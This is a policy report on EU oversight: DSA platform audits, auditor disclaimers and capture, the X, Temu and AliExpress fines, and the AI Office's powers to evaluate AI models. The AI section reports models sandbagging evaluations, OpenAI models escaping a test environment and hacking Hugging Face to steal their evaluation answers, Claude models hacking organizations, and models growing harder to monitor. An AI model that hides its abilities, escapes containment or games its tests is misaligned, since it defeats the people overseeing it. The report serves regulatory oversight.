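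Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, which they cannot do without interpreting it. A platform's benchmark can help an auditor decide what to measure, but using it to define compliance would let the platform set the standard for its own audit. He acknowledges that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but considers this useful while everyone is still working out what the law requires.

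His argument is strongest on systemic risk, where the rules specifically require the auditor to analyze whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor who only checks that the platform followed its own procedure has not done that analysis. The auditors' caution is easier to defend for vaguer duties that lack such instructions, although FTI managed to assess one by applying standard readability tests to X's terms.

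The rules on testing algorithms contain a similar loophole. Auditors must analyze information about the algorithms, but they have to test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. Holznagel thinks that years of research, journalism and leaks about recommender systems should be enough to raise such doubts. The preamble is more demanding than the articles. Under the preamble, auditors should test algorithmic systems, for example in simulated environments or by deliberately trying to make them fail, and examine the safeguards on chatbots and other applications of large language models.

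### Proposed remedies and the review of the DSA

The simplest remedy is for the Commission to supply more of the missing standards. It did this for child protection in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their safeguards for children with its guidelines. KPMG expects those guidelines to become the main benchmark for auditors. The Commission could do the same for response times, for example, without changing the DSA.

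Solarova and colleagues want auditors to test algorithms with simulated users. For example, to check compliance with the ban on profiling minors for advertising, an auditor could create several simulated accounts of 15-year-olds, give each a different interest and see whether the advertisements they see start to differ. Outside researchers already run similar tests, but an auditor could also check the results against the platform's records.

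*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decision tree for assessing harms to fundamental rights. The assessor works through each part of a platform, the people it might affect and the right at stake, then judges how severe, long-lasting and reversible the interference is. The researchers developed the tree in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented user scenarios. It has not yet been shown to work in a real audit, but it would at least make auditors record the reasoning behind each judgment.

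The platform would still choose its auditor under all of these changes. Solarova and colleagues say too little attention has been given to alternatives such as rotating firms more often and creating publicly funded audit bodies. The Commission could also appoint the auditors itself and recover the cost through the supervisory fee it already charges. This would remove the auditors' incentive to please the platform, but they would then depend on the Commission for work and might hesitate to contradict it. Having the Commission appoint auditors would also require amending Article 37.

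How urgent that is depends on how one reads the results. The large number of negative opinions suggests that auditors don't just approve whatever their clients do. But most of those opinions concern procedures that a platform can fix cheaply, and an audit firm that wanted to keep its client could be strict about these while going easy on the recommender system. The published reports don't show whether auditors did this or were just being cautious about a vague law.

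The Commission could consider the question in its evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The call for evidence runs from 4 December 2026 to 22 January 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several subjects the evaluation will cover, including complaint handling and codes of conduct. Independent audits are not on the list, but it is not exhaustive and respondents can still raise them.

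According to UKE's *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91*, an earlier review, published on 17 November 2025, covered how the Commission designates platforms and how the DSA fits with other EU laws. If the Commission keeps to its timetable, it may finish the new evaluation before anyone has read the first audit of ChatGPT.

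## When auditor and regulator examine the same platform: X, Temu and AliExpress

In August 2024 X's auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that the company's handling of systemic risk broke the DSA. X declined to follow its recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the same duties because the Commission was investigating them. Most of the big audit firms withhold their opinion in this situation, so audits often reach no conclusion on the duties the Commission suspects a platform of breaching.

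### X changes its auditor

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews the conclusions of all 19 first-round audits on Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X was the only company to receive a negative opinion on either article.

FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and data practices, all of which the law requires platforms to examine. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it. FTI also could not confirm that X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment, so it gave no conclusion on that duty.

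Besides citing missing paperwork, FTI criticized X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. The policy leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. FTI expected X to consider also that leaving the posts up might add to the risk.

FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), named after X's Irish company, lists a forensic accountant and an information systems specialist on the audit team. Dispute investigators may be more willing than financial auditors to give a client bad news, but this is a guess based on one firm.

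X had to respond formally to each recommendation, which it did in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The last reason has some merit, because X could have rebuilt its risk assessment to suit FTI and then had to redo it. But X would need to be able to produce its assessment of data risks under any reading of the law.

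X's next audit, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO looked at 75 requirements:

- 51 received a positive opinion or a positive opinion with comments;
- 14 concerned situations that had not arisen, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures;
- 10 received no opinion because of the Commission's investigation.

The ten included the main duties on systemic risk and the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access to public data. BDO did not give a negative opinion on any single requirement, but its overall opinion was "Negative" purely because the ten were missing. That is odd, since the audit rules, which BDO summarizes in its report, reserve a negative overall opinion for a platform that has failed at least one requirement. In a tally of overall opinions, X therefore looks like a platform whose auditor had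 found a breach.

In early December, when some of the 2026 reports had yet to appear, it was still unclear how that year's audit had treated the ten requirements. The Commission's decision of December 2025 should have removed BDO's stated reason for staying silent on half of them, because it explained at length how the Commission interprets them. But X has gone to court, and Albert worries that auditors could extend the same reasoning until the last appeal is over, which might take years.

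The Commission is still investigating X's compliance with the systemic risk duties, and it widened that investigation in January 2026. X's 2026 risk report acknowledges that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere, as Scott and Jahangir point out. The Commission is investigating images made with X's own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who gives no opinion on Article 34 does not have to say whether the report's focus on images made elsewhere is acceptable.

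### Why auditors withhold their opinions

EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition called the European Contact Group. In a position paper, the group advises auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. According to Albert, this advice led to disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. FTI did not follow the advice.

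The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO took the open proceedings as a sign that X's measures might be inadequate, but said it did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to design its tests. This concern is serious because an auditor has to reach a high level of confidence that a company complies, which is hard when a regulator has a file suggesting otherwise.

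The argument is much stronger for positive opinions than for negative ones. Unseen evidence can easily overturn a finding that a platform complies, but will rarely excuse a failure the auditor has already found. Nothing in the Commission's file could have made up for the risk assessment that X failed to show FTI. So an auditor could reasonably decline to clear a platform under investigation and still report the breaches it finds.

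Much of the Commission's evidence also comes from the platform. In the AliExpress case, the Commission used the company's risk reports, its replies to information requests, third-party material and the Commission's own tests. An auditor could have asked AliExpress for the first two and run similar tests itself. The Commission sent X its objections on deceptive design, the advertising archive and data access in July 2024, more than a year before BDO finished, though confidentiality rules may have limited what X could share.

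Albert thinks the unstated reason is liability. If an auditor clears a platform and the Commission then fines it, the auditor could face a lawsuit or professional discipline. A client might also object to a negative opinion that turned out stricter than the Commission's. BDO has tried to limit this exposure by accepting no responsibility for its report to anyone but X, as far as the law allows. That leaves users and researchers who relied on the report with little recourse.

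Daniel Holznagel, whose criticism of the first audits went well beyond this practice, has argued that the legal basis for such disclaimers is doubtful, as Albert reports. The rules let an auditor explain why it was not possible to reach an opinion, and the dispute seems to be about what "possible" means. An auditor may be unable to judge if a platform refuses to hand over data. An investigation does not reduce the auditor's access, though it makes a mistake more embarrassing, and FTI's audit showed that a firm could reach conclusions while an investigation was under way.

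The auditors can reply that the law demands reasonable assurance, which they cannot provide when they know of evidence they haven't seen. That might justify a disclaimer if an auditor still has doubts after testing, but it is a poor reason not to test at all. BDO wrote that it had been unable to test the ten requirements.

The Commission had not formally addressed the practice when Albert wrote, after the second round of reports. But it has treated audits as worth protecting. It refused a journalist's request for X's 2023 risk report partly because disclosure could undermine an independent audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticized the Commission's handling of the request.

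According to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), the Commission's investigations still constrained overall conclusions in the second round of audits. The Commission could probably change this with a page of guidance stating that auditors must test duties under investigation and report any breach they find.

### What the auditors had said before the three fines

The Commission's three fines are the obvious place to check the audits against an official finding.

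| Platform and fine | Breach | Opened | Decision | Auditor on the same duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million | Deceptive "verified" badges, inadequate advertising archive, obstructed access to public data for researchers | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | FTI, 2024: X cited its conclusions on the archive in its defense. BDO, 2025: no opinion on any of the three |
| Temu, €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | No audit report in the second round, published in late 2025 |
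| AliExpress, €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the risk of illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | KPMG, 2024: disclaimer of opinion |

The Commission and X's auditor, FTI, came closest to direct conflict over X's advertising archive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) has a section answering X's "claim regarding the conclusions of the independent audit", so FTI had presumably written something about the archive that X found helpful. The Commission still found a breach, and it cited the audit report when it discussed the archive's search tool.

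Any auditor could easily have found some of the archive's faults. The file X published of posts that users had declared commercial contained every entry 57 times and was too large to open fully in standard software. The law also requires an interface through which researchers' software can search the archive, and X's was still malfunctioning when Commission staff tried it on 6 February 2025. That date falls within BDO's audit period, and BDO could have run the same test without access to the Commission's file.

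In the other two cases, the auditors had given no verdict to compare. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces breaches of both risk duties, and PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) gives the details. AliExpress had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it overestimated how well its detection system worked. It judged its moderation by a single figure that did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared or reappeared in similar form.

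In its own tests, the Commission found many illegal products that AliExpress had recommended or advertised before removing them. Some stayed online for weeks after the company detected them. Sellers also avoided stricter checks by putting products in the wrong category.

KPMG had given a disclaimer on these duties in 2024, although it recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. AliExpress then changed auditors, the only company besides X to do so among the 19 that had published two rounds of reports. Since KPMG had not given it a negative opinion on systemic risk, the change is weak evidence that they disagreed about that subject. AliExpress plans to appeal the fine, DW reported. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the decision disproportionate.

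According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An auditor could have noticed this fault just by reading the assessment. To find out how bad the problem was, the Commission had an independent testing organization buy products from Temu. A very high share of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

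The Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2025, before Temu had published any audit. Temu disagreed with the fine, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. In a second case, the Commission provisionally found on 17 November 2026 that Temu's safeguards were also inadequate, including its product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. This case may allow a better comparison between the auditor and the Commission if Temu's auditor gives an opinion on those safeguards before the final decision.

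Meta's cases are still at the preliminary stage and have the same problem. The July 2026 findings on addictive design mention children and vulnerable adults in particular, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. They cover the same four features as the earlier findings on TikTok, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) shows.

The provisional findings of 3 December concern scam advertisements, which the European Commission says have been displayed billions of times in the EU. It thinks Meta did not sufficiently assess known tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments, or do enough to detect the fake accounts that post scams in bulk. EY had declined to give an opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for both services in 2024, so there is no audit opinion for these findings to contradict.

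Cases that end in commitments don't help either, because the Commission closes them without deciding whether there was a breach. It did this with Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and with several concerns about AliExpress, including the transparency of the platform's recommender system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

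### How little the comparison shows

By December 2026, all four services whose auditors had given disclaimers on systemic risk in 2024 had received at least preliminary findings on it. This overlap is partly circular, because the auditors gave disclaimers because the Commission was investigating, and the Commission was investigating because it suspected a breach. The audits added nothing on those duties, but the overlap does not show what the auditors would have found if they had tried to assess them.

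X is the reverse case. FTI gave a clear negative opinion on its risk management, but the Commission has not yet ruled on it. So no platform has received both an auditor's verdict and a final Commission decision on systemic risk.

Even a few direct comparisons would not settle much. Suppose that auditors had given opinions in all three cases that ended in fines and had missed the breach every time. If auditors catch a share $q$ of breaches, the chance of three misses in a row is $(1-q)^3$. That chance falls to 5% only when

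$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

Three straight misses would therefore be compatible with auditors who catch as many as 63% of breaches. Even ten straight misses would only lower that limit to 26%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a fair sample, but the Commission picks the platforms it suspects. The comparison also leaves out any breach that both the auditor and the Commission overlook.

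The auditor and the Commission can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they apply different standards. An auditor gives an opinion on one year, tolerates errors below a set threshold, and often uses the platform's own benchmark. The Commission looks for a breach anywhere in the period it investigates and has to prove it well enough to withstand a court challenge.

AliExpress uses a single figure to measure how well its moderation works. An auditor who checks procedures could give a positive opinion because the company has such a measure. The Commission examined whether the figure measured the right thing and concluded that it did not. Albert found that, on systemic risk, first-round auditors mostly checked only that a process existed and that each risk had a matching safeguard.

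The Commission's decisions are also an imperfect yardstick, because courts may change them. In one action against the X decision, the applicant disputes the treatment of Elon Musk and several of his companies as a single economic entity and alleges a breach of its rights of defense, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). If the court annulled the fine on grounds like these, the ruling would not show that the advertising archive was adequate.

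### The case that a client-paid auditor will be lenient

X's change of auditor leads Albert to ask whether the DSA has already fallen victim to "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. The platform chooses its auditor and can replace it.
2. The platform would rather have a favorable opinion.
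3. The auditor wants to keep the client.
4. The law is vague enough that people cannot easily distinguish a lenient opinion from a reasonable one.

The first premise is simply a fact about Article 37, and X has shown what it means in practice.

The second is mostly true, because a negative opinion goes to the Commission and then to the public, and the Commission can use it as evidence. But some managers would rather hear about a problem from their auditor than from a regulator that can fine them, and a compliance team may use a negative opinion to argue for a bigger budget.

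The third is plausible for any business, but FTI does not fit it well. The firm criticised X while X was paying it, so an auditor does not always soften its opinion for fear of losing a client. FTI also found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and was still Pornhub's auditor in 2026, which shows that clients do not always leave after a bad result.

Defenders of the present system usually argue that audit firms have reputations to protect, since a scandal over one client could drive away many others. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, so a platform that wants a well-known firm has few alternatives, which weakens its threat to leave. Defenders also point to liability, since an auditor that signs a false opinion risks being sued.

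Both replies depend on the fourth premise being wrong. Reputation and lawsuits discourage leniency only if someone can detect it. If an auditor says that YouTube has translated all its terms and a reader finds that the Maltese version is missing, the mistake is obvious. If it says that a platform's safeguards against compulsive use are "reasonable", critics can disagree for years without proving the auditor wrong. Disclaimers are even safer for the auditor because they give no opinion that could be proved false. The argument that auditors will be lenient is therefore strongest on systemic risk and much weaker on the procedural duties, where auditors have given many negative opinions.

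The client's power to choose can also make audits more lenient when every auditor is honest. Suppose that half of all audit firms interpret the law strictly and half leniently, and that platforms start out evenly divided between them. Each year, half of the platforms with a strict auditor leave and pick a new firm at random. A quarter of the platforms with strict auditors then end up with lenient ones, while nobody moves the other way. After five years, the share with a strict auditor has fallen from 50% to

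$$0.5 \times 0.75^5 \approx 12\%$$

These numbers are invented, and only two of the 19 platforms actually changed auditors. No firm in the example changes an opinion to please a client, so rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent the drift.

Rotation is a common remedy when auditors get too close to their clients, and other EU audit laws require it. Shortening the DSA's ten-year limit would give auditors less reason to keep any one client happy. But it would do little about a case like X's, where the trouble came from changing auditors. If the platform still picks the successor, compulsory rotation even gives it a respectable reason to drop a strict firm.

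EU law on company accounts has a more relevant safeguard. A company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures is not one. A similar rule for DSA audits could also require the new auditor to follow up every negative opinion from its predecessor. Under such a rule, X could still have declined to renew FTI's contract, but BDO would have had to say whether FTI's criticisms still applied.

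### Changing who picks, pays and checks the auditor

Under more ambitious proposals, platforms would no longer choose their own auditors. The regulator could assign an auditor, perhaps at random from an approved list. It could pay auditors a fixed price from a pool funded by all platforms. It could also check auditors' work by repeating a sample of it.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested all three together in a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. In the experimental group, auditors were randomly assigned to factories, were paid from a central pool and knew that other inspectors might repeat their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully,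 and the factories then cut their pollution.

This is encouraging, but inspectors in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A similar scheme under the DSA could recheck whether X's archive works or how many moderators AliExpress employs. Two competent auditors could still disagree about whether a safeguard is "reasonable", so repeating that part of an audit would reveal differences of opinion as well as poor work. The Commission would first have to define more precisely what it expects.

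Having the regulator assign auditors would not end the disclaimers either. If it replaced KPMG with BDO at random, the new auditor would still belong to an industry group that recommends them. The regulator would also have few specialists to choose from at first, and might need to exclude a firm that audits the platform's accounts or advises its competitors.

If platforms paid into a pool the way they pay the Commission's supervisory fee, a loss-making platform would pay nothing towards its own audit. A separate charge based on the cost of each audit would be fairer, and the Commission could still pass the money to an auditor the platform had not chosen.

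Inspecting the audit firms may be the easiest of the three to add, because it doesn't require changing the existing contracts. Financial auditors are already subject to such inspection. Albert notes that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA. The DSA has no comparable system, although the Commission can demand information from audit firms. Repeating even a few of their tests each year would give firms a reason to be careful with the rest, if the Commission published the results.

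The DSA already gives the European Commission more control over the audit that follows a finding of breach, because the platform must name the auditor and its method in the action plan it submits for approval. X was free to ignore FTI's recommendations in 2024, but the Commission says it will have to carry out the recommendations of the auditor that checks its fixes.

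## The AI Office's power to evaluate AI models

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, it can examine a model itself or have outside experts do so, and the company does not choose the inspector. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. By early December, it had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies but had not announced an evaluation of any model.

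### What Articles 91 to 93 and 101 allow

Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. For the first year, the Commission could not fine developers for ignoring these duties.

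Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the developer's model. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Without evaluations, the AI Office could still ask questions and propose fines, but it would have trouble ordering better safeguards. As under the DSA, a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

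PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93, provided it acted intentionally or negligently.

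Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the harshest of these measures on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. He replied that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

### Starting an evaluation and getting access

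The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the developer's answers were not enough to judge compliance. It also allows one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the office's scientific panel of independent experts, and in that case the office does not have to ask for documents first. Before requesting access, the office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

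The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies what the developer must open up, by what technical means and by when. The decision can demand:

- an interface for sending the model questions and receiving its answers;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if necessary. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could hardly demand a model's weights to check whether a company had published its training summary.

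The decision can also set a minimum speed for the interface. A test of 100,000 questions would take 69 days at one answer a minute, but less than an hour and a half at 20 answers a second.

Access to the weights matters most when a model might be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model responds poorly to a request for help with a cyberattack, an evaluator cannot tell from that answer whether it lacks the skill or is sandbagging. With the weights, the evaluator can train the model further to see whether the skill appears, or study its internal activity. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR acknowledged that it had lacked important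 information and that its evaluation was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. A developer that saw the test questions in its logs might train the next version of its model to answer them well, much as TikTok might improve the feeds of accounts it recognized as test accounts. But logs also help a company detect theft and dispute a faulty test, so the Commission may disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

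### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can find experts through an open call, from a standing list it draws up after such a call, or through ordinary public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When the Commission checks whether experts are independent, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer. It must also consider their contracts with the company concerned and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they have done evaluations for the Commission before, presumably to avoid experts who depend on it for work.

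None of these ties automatically disqualifies anyone. Each expert must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence has come into serious doubt, who handles confidential information carelessly, or whom the developer's objection has "manifestly and unequivocally" shown to be unsuitable. (The clause about such objections cites the wrong paragraph of the regulation, which may give lawyers something to argue about.)

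Experts must also maintain secure systems and protect the company's secrets. Security matters more for an AI model than for a platform's documents, because anyone who steals the weights has the model itself. The regulation leaves the exact level of security to the Commission.

### The company's rights

The regulation gives a developer no right to comment on an evaluation's results until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which must come before any fine. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes.

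The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's trade secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named in advance by the developer can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, but they are not allowed to show it to the developer. This is a reasonable way to let a developer challenge secret tests without revealing future ones to its engineers. It may not always work, because the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission could argue that its test scripts are internal.

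In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. The power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101, so a company whose product launch was blocked might well argue that the Commission had given itself a power that legislators had not granted.

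The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

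### What changed from the draft

The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft regulation on government access to data*. According to Bertuzzi's (2026) *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, the draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and gave companies at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings. The final version gives them a week more.

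Uuk welcomed the broad access but made seven groups of requests. The Commission partly met the first group, on experts, by adding declarations of interest and a power to dismiss them. It did not adopt the stricter limits Uuk wanted on ties such as research funding and free computing time, or a ban on working for a developer in the 12 months after an appointment. For comparison, the European Medicines Agency keeps experts off its scientific committees if they have worked for a drug company in the previous three years.

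Uuk also argued for looser rules until August 2028, which would have let people move straight from an AI developer to the evaluator's role, because so few others have the skills. The Commission did not adopt that scheme either, but its case-by-case approach leaves room for something similar.

Several other requests are missing from the final text:

- It does not require the Commission to publish a summary of what an evaluation found.
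- Outside researchers and campaign groups get no formal way to submit evidence.
- The Commission can still order interim measures only before proceedings open, although a danger may become clear later.
- There is no minimum length for an evaluation.
- Companies that build products on a model and complain about its developer get no explicit promise of anonymity.

Finally, Uuk asked for access to versions of a model without safeguards as well as the version on sale. The regulation does not mention versions without safeguards, but it allows employee-level access, which would presumably include them.

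The lack of a publication rule is the most serious of these gaps. Outsiders already cannot tell how often ECAT's tests affect a DSA case. If the AI Office evaluated a model and found nothing wrong, the public might never know it had done so, let alone how thorough the evaluation was. The Commission has good reason to keep test questions secret, but it could reveal which model it tested, for which risks, and with what access to the model.

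### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complex than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

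Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Euractiv's article, gives the fullest public account of them. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

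It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same total for all requests, covering companies from the United States, Europe and Asia, so the total does not show that the AI Office was examining the safety of 30 companies' models. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

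By then the AI Office had more urgent incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to steal the answers to their own evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements could be true, since a company that reports an incident to the Commission does not have to tell Parliament.

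On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies about the attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. In November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

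Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission did not confirm this, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That means it had not begun to evaluate OpenAI's or Anthropic's models under Article 92 by then.

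### Whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test

The case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to what happens inside a developer's laboratory, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned in October. The law exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the models were being tested and that the exemption exists so that companies can test dangerous abilities without breaking the law.

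The argument against them starts with Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. That word would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The exemption is also hard to apply if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

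If the exemption covers the attacks, the AI Office may have to wait until a model is on the market before inspecting it, even if the model can do harm during testing. A regional inspectorate would need a law that clearly covers internal use.

### Who would carry out an evaluation

The AI Office's AI safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people at the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen had put the number at over 40 in an answer to a member of the European Parliament around June. The AI Office then had more than 140 staff, and most of those in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

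The two figures probably describe the same unit. The gap could be due to departures, or to different ways of counting national experts on loan or people who had accepted a job but not started. Either way, about 40 people have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation at every major developer. More than three times as many people worked on DSA supervision in 2025.

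Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, explains why the AI Office has grown slowly. The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but it evidently fell short. Advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the office also faced political pressure to balance nationalities. Some applicants took other jobs while they waited months for an answer.

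The UK's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The comparison slightly favours the institute because it has no law to enforce, but its staffing suggests that a public body can recruit technical staff if it can set its own hiring terms. A regional inspectorate that reserved jobs for its own citizens would lose much of that advantage.

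Mätzler reports that the AI Office has now appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations. Applications closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant in autumn 2025.

The AI Office also relies on contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This gives it specialist skills without permanent hires, but it still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), which hosts ECAT, has done research for the AI Office on subjects such as safety benchmarks. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the JRC a formal role in evaluations, so ECAT's experience with platforms will help only if the Commission chooses to use it.

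Before August, staff and contractors also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had caused alarm. OpenAI had approached the Commission about access to its model, while talks with Anthropic were harder, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now require access, but a developer may still dispute the terms, and 40 people cannot pursue many disputes at once.

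### How the powers compare with the DSA

| Power | DSA, for designated platforms | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | To the platform and others who may know something | To the developer |
| Examining the system | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | Evaluation, with access up to the weights and source code |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Not in Articles 91 to 93 |
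| Orders to preserve records | Yes | No express power |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
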